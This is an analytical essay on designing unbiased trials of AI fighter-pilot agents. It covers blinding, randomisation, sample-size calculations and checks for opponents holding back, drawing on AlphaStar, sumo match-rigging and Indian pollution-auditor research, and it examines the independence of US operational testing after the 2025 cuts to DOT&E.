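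The final version reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals (2019), in *Reporting Summary*, states that the team consulted Blizzard and professional players about how many games it needed, played 360, and excluded none. Blizzard's matchmaking system, which DeepMind did not control, chose the opponents and their order. DeepMind released recordings of all the games.

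DeepMind had an obvious interest in AlphaStar winning, and the professional player who vouched for the fairness of AlphaStar's limits was on DeepMind's team. But AlphaStar's opponents were outsiders, Blizzard's software matched them with AlphaStar, and the game software determined the winner. DeepMind therefore had few chances to influence the games in AlphaStar's favor once they had begun.

The secrecy did not last. Scientific American reports that players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and saw actions in the recordings that would be extremely hard for a human. This happened after 50 games, and Vinyals and colleagues stopped that stage of the test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. They used several accounts for the final stage to make the program harder to identify.

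Vinyals and colleagues say that even with anonymous games they "do not directly measure" how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Their training data suggests that this matters, because an agent can do well against general opposition and still lose to a specialist. The team had trained some agents, called exploiters, to look for weaknesses in the others. It found about three million loops that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. In each loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, A usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

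### Hiding who is flying a fighter

Blinding is harder to arrange in the air, but some test aircraft make it possible. The X-62A carries a safety pilot even when the AI agent is flying, so an opponent can't tell who is in control by looking at the cockpit. Before each fight, the crew could use a sealed draw to decide whether the safety pilot or the agent flies, and keep the result from the opponent and the scorers.

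These human-flown control sorties also show how much the set-up helps whoever is in the X-62A. Suppose the agent wins 70% of its fights, and human pilots win 68% in the same jet, from the same starting positions and with the same data about the opponent. Most of the agent's advantage would then appear to come from the set-up. If the human pilots won only 50%, the agent's flying would more likely explain its advantage. But a control pilot who wants the machine to look good could fly badly, so the organisers should use several and reward them for winning too. Even with the same data, a human pilot may not absorb it as quickly as software can.

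An agent's flying style may reveal that it is a machine. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, point out that software for uncrewed combat aircraft doesn't need to behave like a human. A pilot who met Falco's head-on passes, or saw the X-62A push its nose down in order to turn left, might guess at once that no person was flying. Limits on how the agent moves could disguise it, but the trial would then test a different machine from the one the air force plans to use. Smaller clues can also identify an agent, as AlphaStar's matching accounts showed. In a combat trial, a delay while engineers load software or a change in the radio calls could reveal which opponent is the machine.

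Organisers can check whether the blinding worked by asking the opponent after each fight whether he thought a human or the agent was flying. If humans flew 20 of 40 fights, he would be right about 20 times by guessing, and 27 times or more only about 2% of the time. If he does that well, the organisers should report that the blinding failed, because he may have fought the agent differently.

Uncrewed fighters such as the FQ-44A have no cockpit, so an opponent close enough to see one knows that no pilot is aboard. Blinding is more practical beyond visual range, where the opponent sees only a radar contact. Safety also complicates blinding, since a pilot in a close fight needs to know that the other aircraft may do something unexpected. The team can brief every fight as though the agent might be flying and use the same safety distances in each, although this makes the human-flown fights more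 cautious than usual.

Blinding the scorers is easier. Someone outside the scoring team can remove the labels from the recordings, shuffle them and show only the few seconds around each shot, which leaves little of the agent's style to recognise. This guards against scorers favouring the machine, as medical assessors tend to favour a new treatment. It can't correct the result if the opponent held back during the fight.

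### Leaving the order to chance

A random draw should also decide the starting positions and the order of the fights. Suppose an opponent wins 50% of his fights in the morning but 40% in the afternoon, after several hard turns have tired him. If the agent flies only in the afternoon, its win rate rises by ten percentage points even though it flies no better. Engineers could cause this by accident if they needed the morning to prepare the software.

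Chance can still produce a lopsided order in a short trial. The organisers can limit this by dividing the fights into groups, each with equal numbers of human-flown and AI-flown fights in random order. They should not redraw an order just because they dislike it. Safety also limits randomisation, because a team has to build up from easy manoeuvres to dangerous ones, as the X-62A's crews did in 2023. The team can finish that build-up first and randomise only the fights that count.

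### Fixing the rules and counting every run

If the organisers choose the measure of success after seeing the data, they can usually find one that favours their side. Suppose an agent is no better than its opponents, and analysts compare them on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of wrongly putting the agent ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Before the first take-off, a written plan should therefore name one main measure, the number of fights, the weapon model and how safety takeovers will be treated.

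Such a plan can be wrong, as in 1977, when officials kept using rules that they knew were distorting the results. The organisers should state in the plan who may change it and how. If someone changes it after people have seen some of the scores, the organisers can report the results under both the old and new rules.

Scoring from instrument data removes most of the scorers' discretion, but the weapon model can still favour one side in every fight. The organisers can choose two or three plausible missile models in advance and score the same flight recordings with each. If the agent wins under all of them, the choice made little difference, but if the winner changes, readers should know that the result depends on the missile model. Oberle (1974), in *An Air Combat Maneuver Conversion Model*, described a way to evaluate dogfights on instrumented test ranges, so the general approach is not new.

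The organisers also need to account for runs that produced no winner. Suppose they plan 85 fights, abort six, and the agent wins 56 of the other 79, or 71%. Its win rate would be 66% if it would have lost all six aborted fights and 73% if it would have won them all, so the missing fights make little difference. With 30 aborted fights, the range would be too wide to be very useful. Numbering every run before take-off makes it harder for anyone to reclassify a defeat as practice.

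### How sumo wrestlers gave themselves away

Even with all these rules, an opponent can still quietly fight below his ability. Economists detected something similar in Japanese sumo by comparing results when the stakes differed. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) examines about 32,000 bouts between top wrestlers from 1989 to 2000. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins guarantee him a higher ranking, while seven or fewer mean a lower one. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other, so a wrestler on 7-7 usually needs to win his last bout much more than an opponent on 8-6 does.

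If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout was fair, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. Wrestlers who needed an eighth win on the last day won about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

Wrestlers who needed a win might have tried harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort couldn't explain. When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had needed the earlier win did about seven percentage points worse than expected, which suggests he was returning a favour. The extra wins also disappeared when the media were reporting on match-rigging, and when the opponent was in the running for a prize and had more to lose.

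In 2011, text messages that police found on confiscated phones proved that wrestlers had been rigging bouts, according to Hori and Iwamoto in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*. They analysed about 390,000 bouts and found that the sanctioned wrestlers were, on average, those whose results had looked most suspicious. After the scandal, rigging fell below the level the statistics could detect.

Sumo wrestlers had reason to make deals because one win was worth much more to them than the others. A trial should therefore pay its pilots the same amount for every win, with no bonus for reaching a target.

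The organisers could also draw lots before each fight to decide whether the pilot would earn a large prize for winning, and tell him the result. If he beats the agent more often when the prize is large, he was probably holding back in the other fights. Duggan and Levitt had to separate extra effort from rigging, but anyone measuring the agent's skill can treat the two alike, because the low-stakes fights overstate that skill in either case. Showing that the pilot held back knowingly would require other evidence.

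Air forces can't stage 32,000 fights. Suppose a pilot wins 50% of high-stakes fights and 25% of the rest, a gap as large as the one in sumo. A test would need about 46 independent fights at each level of stakes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Comparing a pilot with himself

Flight data can show more about each fight than who won. Analysts can compare how hard a pilot turns, how soon he attacks and how many valid shots he passes up against the agent and against people. Suppose his hardest turns average 7.5 g against people and 6.8 g against the agent, over five fights of each kind, with a standard deviation of 0.5 g between fights. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.32 g, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors, which is enough to justify watching the recordings and asking him about it.

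Gentler turns against the agent aren't enough to accuse a pilot of losing on purpose. The agent may fly in a way that calls for gentler turns, or end fights before he can turn hard. Analysts who compare ten measures for each of 17 pilots should also expect eight or nine of the 170 comparisons to look unusual by chance at the 5% significance level.

The blind fights provide a better comparison. If a pilot fights hard when he doesn't know his opponent is the agent, then eases off once he knows, that knowledge is the most likely cause. The organisers would need to use the same starting positions and allow for what he had learned in between. A pilot who holds back equally against everyone would pass this check, but the control sorties should reveal his poor record against people.

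### How many fights and how many pilots

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether an agent is better than the pilots it fights or only their equal. The organisers accept a 5% risk of wrongly declaring an equal agent better, and want an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of recognising an agent that truly wins 70% of its fights. If the fights are independent, the usual formula gives the number they need:

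n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² = 36.5

On the bell curve, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% power. Rounding up gives 37 fights, and the agent would have to win at least 24 of them. An evenly matched agent would do that by luck 4.9% of the time.

Results from fights against the same pilot are correlated, because his skill, habits and motives affect all of them. This within-pilot correlation, ρ, is 0 if one result doesn't help predict his others and 1 if all his results are the same. With m fights per pilot, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many fights as it would if the results were independent. For five fights per pilot and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the trial needs 37 × 2.2, or about 82 fights, which means 17 pilots.

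| Fights per pilot | Fights needed | Pilots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 49 | 25 |
| 5 | 82 | 17 |
| 10 | 137 | 14 |

If each of the 17 pilots flies five times, the agent will need to win about 54 of the 85 fights. At the same correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of fights against one pilot would give only as much information as about 3.3 independent fights (1/0.3). Using more pilots addresses this problem and the risk that one opponent holds back.

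The control sorties add to the number of fights needed. If the organisers must estimate win rates for both the agent and the human pilots, they need about 74 independent fights for each to tell 70% from 50%. They need somewhat fewer if the same opponents face both, because differences between the opponents partly cancel out.

The open part of the trial can be much smaller. Three or four pilots with no ties to the programme could spend a month with recordings of the agent and a simulator that runs its software. If one of them finds a promising tactic, that pilot can try it in ten live fights. An agent that normally wins 70% of its fights would lose eight or more of the ten about 0.2% of the time, so eight losses would be strong evidence of a real weakness. The organisers should specify the tactic before the ten fights begin, because otherwise the pilot might try many tactics and report the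 luckiest.

### What to fly and what to simulate

At the rate of the X-62A's April 2026 intercepts, 27 in eight flights, 85 fights would take about 25 flights. That is more than Air Combat Evolution made in ten months, and the control sorties would add to the total. According to Search, preparing the programme's agents for flight involved dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning, and the whole programme cost tens of millions of dollars. That is a lot for a research project, but a $50 million trial would cost less than 1% of the $5.8 billion that the Air Force planned to spend on uncrewed fighters over five years.

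The trial team can do much of the search for the agent's weaknesses in simulation. Human pilots can fight the agent hundreds of times without fuel or danger, and researchers can train adversary programs against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The opponents need to be people or specially trained adversaries, since Gorton and colleagues report that the computer-controlled aircraft in today's pilot training tend to be predictable and unrealistic. The team can then save its flights for the blind comparison and the few tactics that beat the agent in simulation.

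A simulator also lets pilots try manoeuvres that safety rules forbid in the air, such as passing within 100 feet of the agent. If a tactic depends on such a manoeuvre, the team could have the agent fly a real aircraft against a simulated opponent that a pilot controls from the ground. This would test the agent's response in real flight without risking a collision, although the pilot would not feel the g-forces.

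Some weaknesses will appear only in the air. Search notes that infrared cameras can lose a target when it doesn't stand out against the sky, and that radar warning receivers can report threats that aren't there. A simulator includes these faults only if someone has thought to model them. It can also create false weaknesses, and a tactic that beats the agent by exploiting a software error may do nothing against a real jet. The live fights should include some tactics that failed in simulation as well as those that succeeded, so that the team can learn how often the simulator missed a real weakness or created a false one.

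## Who can run the test and publish the result independently?

A good test plan protects against bias only if someone outside the programme can insist on it, see all the data and publish an unwelcome result. In the United States, Congress gave most of these powers to an office inside the Pentagon in 1983. The office still has these powers, but the Defense Secretary cut its civilian posts by three quarters in 2025 and has since restored only some of those posts. No published account indicates that the office is evaluating the first large exercise of the uncrewed fighters the Air Force has begun to buy.

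### What the law requires

The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), after problems with weapons such as the M16 rifle. The President appoints the director, who must be a civilian confirmed by the Senate. Under section 139 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, the director reports directly to the Defense Secretary and can demand any test data the office needs. The same section requires operational tests to take place in the field.

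Section 4171 gives the director some control over purchases. A major weapons programme may build a limited number of early aircraft, but it may not begin full-rate production until it completes its operational test. The armed services fly these tests, but the director must approve the plan first and afterwards report to the secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A study that relies only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as an operational test, so a score like AlphaDogfight's could not meet the requirement.

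The law also bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major programme, except in jobs that the Pentagon plans for them to do in combat. This exception could matter a great deal for AI agents. If a company's engineers will load and adjust the agent's software in a war, they may also do so during the test, despite their obvious interest in the result. A consultant who helped develop or test a weapon for the manufacturer or the armed services generally can't advise the director on that weapon, though the director can waive this rule.

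The office often gives verdicts that a programme would not want to announce. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office found 89 of the 167 systems (53%) it assessed between fiscal years 2016 and 2024 operationally effective. In fiscal 2025 it found four of 11 effective. That drop could easily be chance, because if the true rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 systems would pass about 21% of the time.

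The office also judges the tests. Of the 26 it reviewed in fiscal 2025, it called 16 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. The shortcomings included unrealistic conditions, poor simulations and equipment that differed from what troops would receive. It rejected one overall test strategy that year because the programme lacked the resources to check that its simulations matched reality.

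### Rules written for AI

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers problems that don't arise with most weapons, such as how well people work with the software and whether old test results still apply after engineers retrain it. An earlier directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires evidence that autonomous weapons will work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, which a trial against a target that flies a set pattern could not provide.

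In March 2026 DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals to support faster purchasing. The announcement didn't cancel manual 5000.101, so it may well still apply, but anyone planning a trial for 2027 can't count on its requirements lasting.

Even a strict manual needs people to enforce it. Someone has to read the test plan for an AI agent, notice that the opponent won't be allowed to jam the agent's sensors, and have the authority to send the plan back.

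### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to stop any work the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that he cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times. The number of posts had recovered to 45 by September.

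The part of the office that oversees aircraft lost most of its people. In a June 2026 review of the changes, GAO listed 14 air warfare posts before the order, four immediately afterwards and six in January 2026.

The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended. But the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Testers need to understand electronic warfare to assess an AI fighter that depends on radar and data links.

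Some losses were less visible. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When its contract stopped, the office's staff lost ready access to the data for about two months. Hegseth's order also removed deputy directors who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Their lower-ranking replacements may find it harder to tell a general that his test is inadequate.

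The office oversees few of the programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets the services skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Staff told GAO they feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational testing. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

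GAO's warnings rest largely on interviews with staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and Military Times notes that the review confirmed no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But this is not very reassuring yet, because a new weapon's faults may take years to appear and a smaller office is likely to find fewer of them.

### Does the office duplicate work?

Hegseth said in his memo that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons deliveries, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The argument about duplication has some merit, because each service has its own operational testers. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) does most of the Air Force's testing. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary who rode in the X-62A, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*)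 that the office added value but was also burdensome, and that scaling it back "might make some sense".

William LaPlante, who ran the Pentagon's purchasing under President Biden, answered that AFOTEC might not have the clout to get a fault fixed, while the independent office does because the press and Congress read its reports. His defence carries extra weight because the office used to criticise programmes he was responsible for. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, said it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission after the cuts. He summed up the incentive behind the cuts as "No testers, no failures", but offered no evidence that anyone had acted on it.

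The claimed saving is about $1.1 million a year for each of the 265 programmes that the office used to oversee. Whether the cuts save taxpayers money overall depends on whether the office regularly caught faults that would have cost more than this to fix later, and whether the services' own testers would have caught them anyway. The Pentagon has not published an analysis that settles the question. In a letter released in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking for one (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Congress had also ordered a report on how the cuts affected testing, which the office had not delivered by May 2026.

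The dispute exposed a weakness in the 1983 law, which lets the director send Congress a verdict that the secretary dislikes but let the secretary decide how many people the director had to reach it. Congress has since tried to fix this in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

### Who gets to read the verdict

The director sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress. If it contains classified information, the law also requires an unclassified version, and for decades the office posted one on its website.

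On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports, according to POGO. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал, gives a more specific reason, the fear that enemies could use AI to exploit the data. That fear is reasonable in principle, since software could combine minor details from hundreds of reports into a useful list of weaknesses. But the office had already judged each report safe to publish, and POGO could still open the files on the Pentagon's website on 17 August. Anyone who had kept the old addresses could do the same, so removing the links hindered the public more than a determined enemy.

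POGO has long campaigned for the office and argues that the removal appears to break the law, partly because another statute requires the Pentagon to publish the reports it must send to Congress. Warren and Norcross demanded that the office restore the reports (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). In a similar dispute a few years earlier, the office began withholding previously public information from its annual report, then reversed course a year later after members of Congress objected (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*, 2023).

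Officials and legislators can still read the reports, but LaPlante argued that public attention gives the office its influence. A programme manager who expects only a classified report may have less reason to fix a fault before the next report.

### Four drones at Emerald Flag

The Air Force's first uncrewed fighters, Anduril's FQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' rival FQ-42A Vengeance, show how much testing can take place without any sign of the independent office. In February 2026, both prototypes were flying with software for combat missions while the Air Force prepared its production decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026). The Air Force has since ordered batches of both and aims to have at least 500 such aircraft by 2032.

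The orders came before the drones had joined any large exercise. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that by 3 December two of each type had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, where they were to work with crewed fighters in a mock attack on an enemy's air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps prepare the drones for service, expected the exercise to be small. He said the Air Force would learn whether the radios and controls worked, and that the exercise would also build "intangibles like trust" in the aircraft.

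An exercise validates a weapon only if the results could also have counted against the weapon. DefenseScoop calls Emerald Flag a "validation event", but published accounts don't say what the drones have to achieve, what opposition they will meet or what would count as a failure. As of early December, the Air Force had reported the flight to Florida but no results.

The latest weapons test also leaves the main question open. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an FQ-42 fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, so the test showed that the aircraft could release the missile safely but could not show that the missile would hit a real aircraft trying to escape.

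Several organisations could judge these drones, and they differ mainly in whom they answer to:

| Organisation | Answers to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| General Atomics, Anduril | Their owners | Build and test the aircraft |
| 96th Test Wing | Air Force Materiel Command | Leads Emerald Flag |
| Experimental Operations Unit | Air Combat Command | Develops tactics and prepares the drones for service |
| AFOTEC | Air Force chief of staff | Runs most Air Force operational tests |
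| DOT&E | Defense Secretary and Congress | Approves operational test plans and reports on the results |
| GAO | Congress | Audits programmes but does not run tests |

The 96th Test Wing, which has led Emerald Flag since 2020, doesn't build or sell the drones, but it and Bartlett's Experimental Operations Unit both belong to the service that has ordered them. The unit also led an earlier exercise with the FQ-44 in California, according to Defence Industry Europe. Trevithick and Altman mention no outside judge for Emerald Flag.

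It is harder to tell whether the independent office oversees the drones. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Oversight List* names the programmes that need outside supervision, and the drones seem to meet its criteria, which include high cost and strong interest from Congress. But the independent office's annual report for fiscal 2025 has chapters on 18 other Air Force programmes and none on the drones. The office may still oversee them, because it wrote chapters on fewer than 100 of the 173 programmes it oversaw, and the report covers the year to September 2025, before most of the prototypes' flying. Without a chapter, though, the public had no independent verdict to read when the Air Force placed its orders.

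### When it makes sense to buy first

In November 2025, Hegseth gave the general case for buying early when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the danger of paying for something that doesn't work. Operational risk is the danger of going to war without something that would have helped. A testing rule based only on acquisition risk is too strict, because even a perfectly tested fighter has no value if it arrives after the war.

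Testers also need aircraft to test. Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes the prototypes as part of an "operational learning" effort, in which early flights shape the tactics and the requirements for later versions. Squadrons can't work out how to use a robotic wingman without flying with one. The law allows for this by permitting limited production before the operational test.

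The size of the first order matters most, because a service can defend a small batch much more easily than a large one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that testing will reveal a fault costing $5 million per aircraft to repair. If the Air Force has bought 20 aircraft, the expected repair bill is 0.3 × 20 × $5 million, or $30 million. If having those 20 a year early is worth $100 million in training and better tests, buying them is sensible. With 500 aircraft, the expected bill is $750 million, but the first 20 would have provided most of the benefit of learning early.

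Buying first also makes sense only if a bad result can still stop the next order. Once a factory has hired its workers and a general has promised Congress 500 aircraft, officials will find it much harder to accept that the design has failed. They could guard against this by stating in advance which results would delay the second batch. If they would buy the remaining aircraft whatever happened at Emerald Flag, the exercise might still improve tactics but would not serve as a check on the purchase.

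Early fielding does not guarantee enough data to evaluate a system, either. In ten of the 28 system evaluations that the independent office published in fiscal 2025, it could not judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability because early tests and early fielding had produced too little data.

The Air Force should also make separate decisions about the aircraft and the AI agent. It buys them under separate contracts and can replace a weak agent without scrapping the jet. Buying airframes early mostly risks money, and it doesn't justify letting an insufficiently tested agent choose targets or fly close to crewed aircraft, which puts lives at risk.

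### Auditors who no longer needed to please

Nobody has run an experiment on how military testers behave when their independence changes. The best evidence comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat, which required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose a customer.

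The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new two-year audit system. For these plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers had engineers measure their pollution too, which showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports were.

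Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the old system, more than the auditors' character, had produced the false reports. The plants also responded to more honest audits by cutting their pollution an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If weapons programmes behaved similarly, an honest test would both identify bad AI agents and give developers a reason to fix them before the test.

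The Gujarat experiment is a limited guide to air combat. The regulator introduced several changes together, so researchers can't tell exactly how much each one contributed. The auditors were private firms competing for business, while military testers draw a salary whatever they report. Nobody can repeat a dogfight exactly, either, whereas an engineer can remeasure a chimney.

### What could carry over to military testers

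Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy, because the recordings of a fight remain available after it ends. A second team, from outside the service, could score a random fifth of the engagements without seeing the first team's verdicts. If the first team had wrongly awarded the AI agent five of 85 fights and the second team re-scored 17, the chance of its sample including at least one of the five would be about 68%, which gives a scorer who knows the odds good reason to be careful. The second team would need the raw data and should be able to choose the sample after the first team has submitted its scores.

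Paying for tests from a central pool is also practical. American programmes often pay for their own operational tests, so a manager who is short of money can save by asking for fewer flights. If Congress gave the testing money to the independent office, the manager would save nothing by asking for a smaller test. The office would then have to resist ordering more flights than a decision needs, since the delay would fall on someone else.

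Drawing the test team for each AI agent by lot from several Air Force squadrons would help less. It would stop a programme from picking testers known to like its product, but every tester would still come from the service that wants the aircraft. Adding Navy or Marine Corps testers would weaken that shared interest, although those services are developing uncrewed fighters too and might prefer a rival design to do well. The pool would also be small, because few people are qualified to test combat AI.

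Paying testers for accuracy would be the hardest part to apply to combat trials, because there is often no second measurement to check their results against. A service could instead protect testers' careers by having someone outside the programme's chain of command write their performance reviews.

Independence depends on who the testers are as well as how they are paid. Britain has no equivalent of the American test office, which has its own statute. QinetiQ, a company that grew out of the government's defence research agency, has run many of the Ministry of Defence's test ranges since 2003 under a long-term contract, and its staff test aircraft alongside military crews. It is independent of most manufacturers whose weapons it tests, but it depends on the ministry that buys them. The National Audit Office can report to Parliament on a troubled programme, but it does not approve test plans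 as the American director does. Sweden separates the roles even less, since the state agency that commissioned the 2025 Gripen flights both buys and tests the armed forces' equipment.

Neither country could simply assign testers at random, because each relies heavily on a single organisation, but they could have outsiders re-score the fights. A small air force could ask an ally that isn't buying the aircraft to do this, provided both governments agreed beforehand to let the ally publish at least whether its scores matched the original ones.
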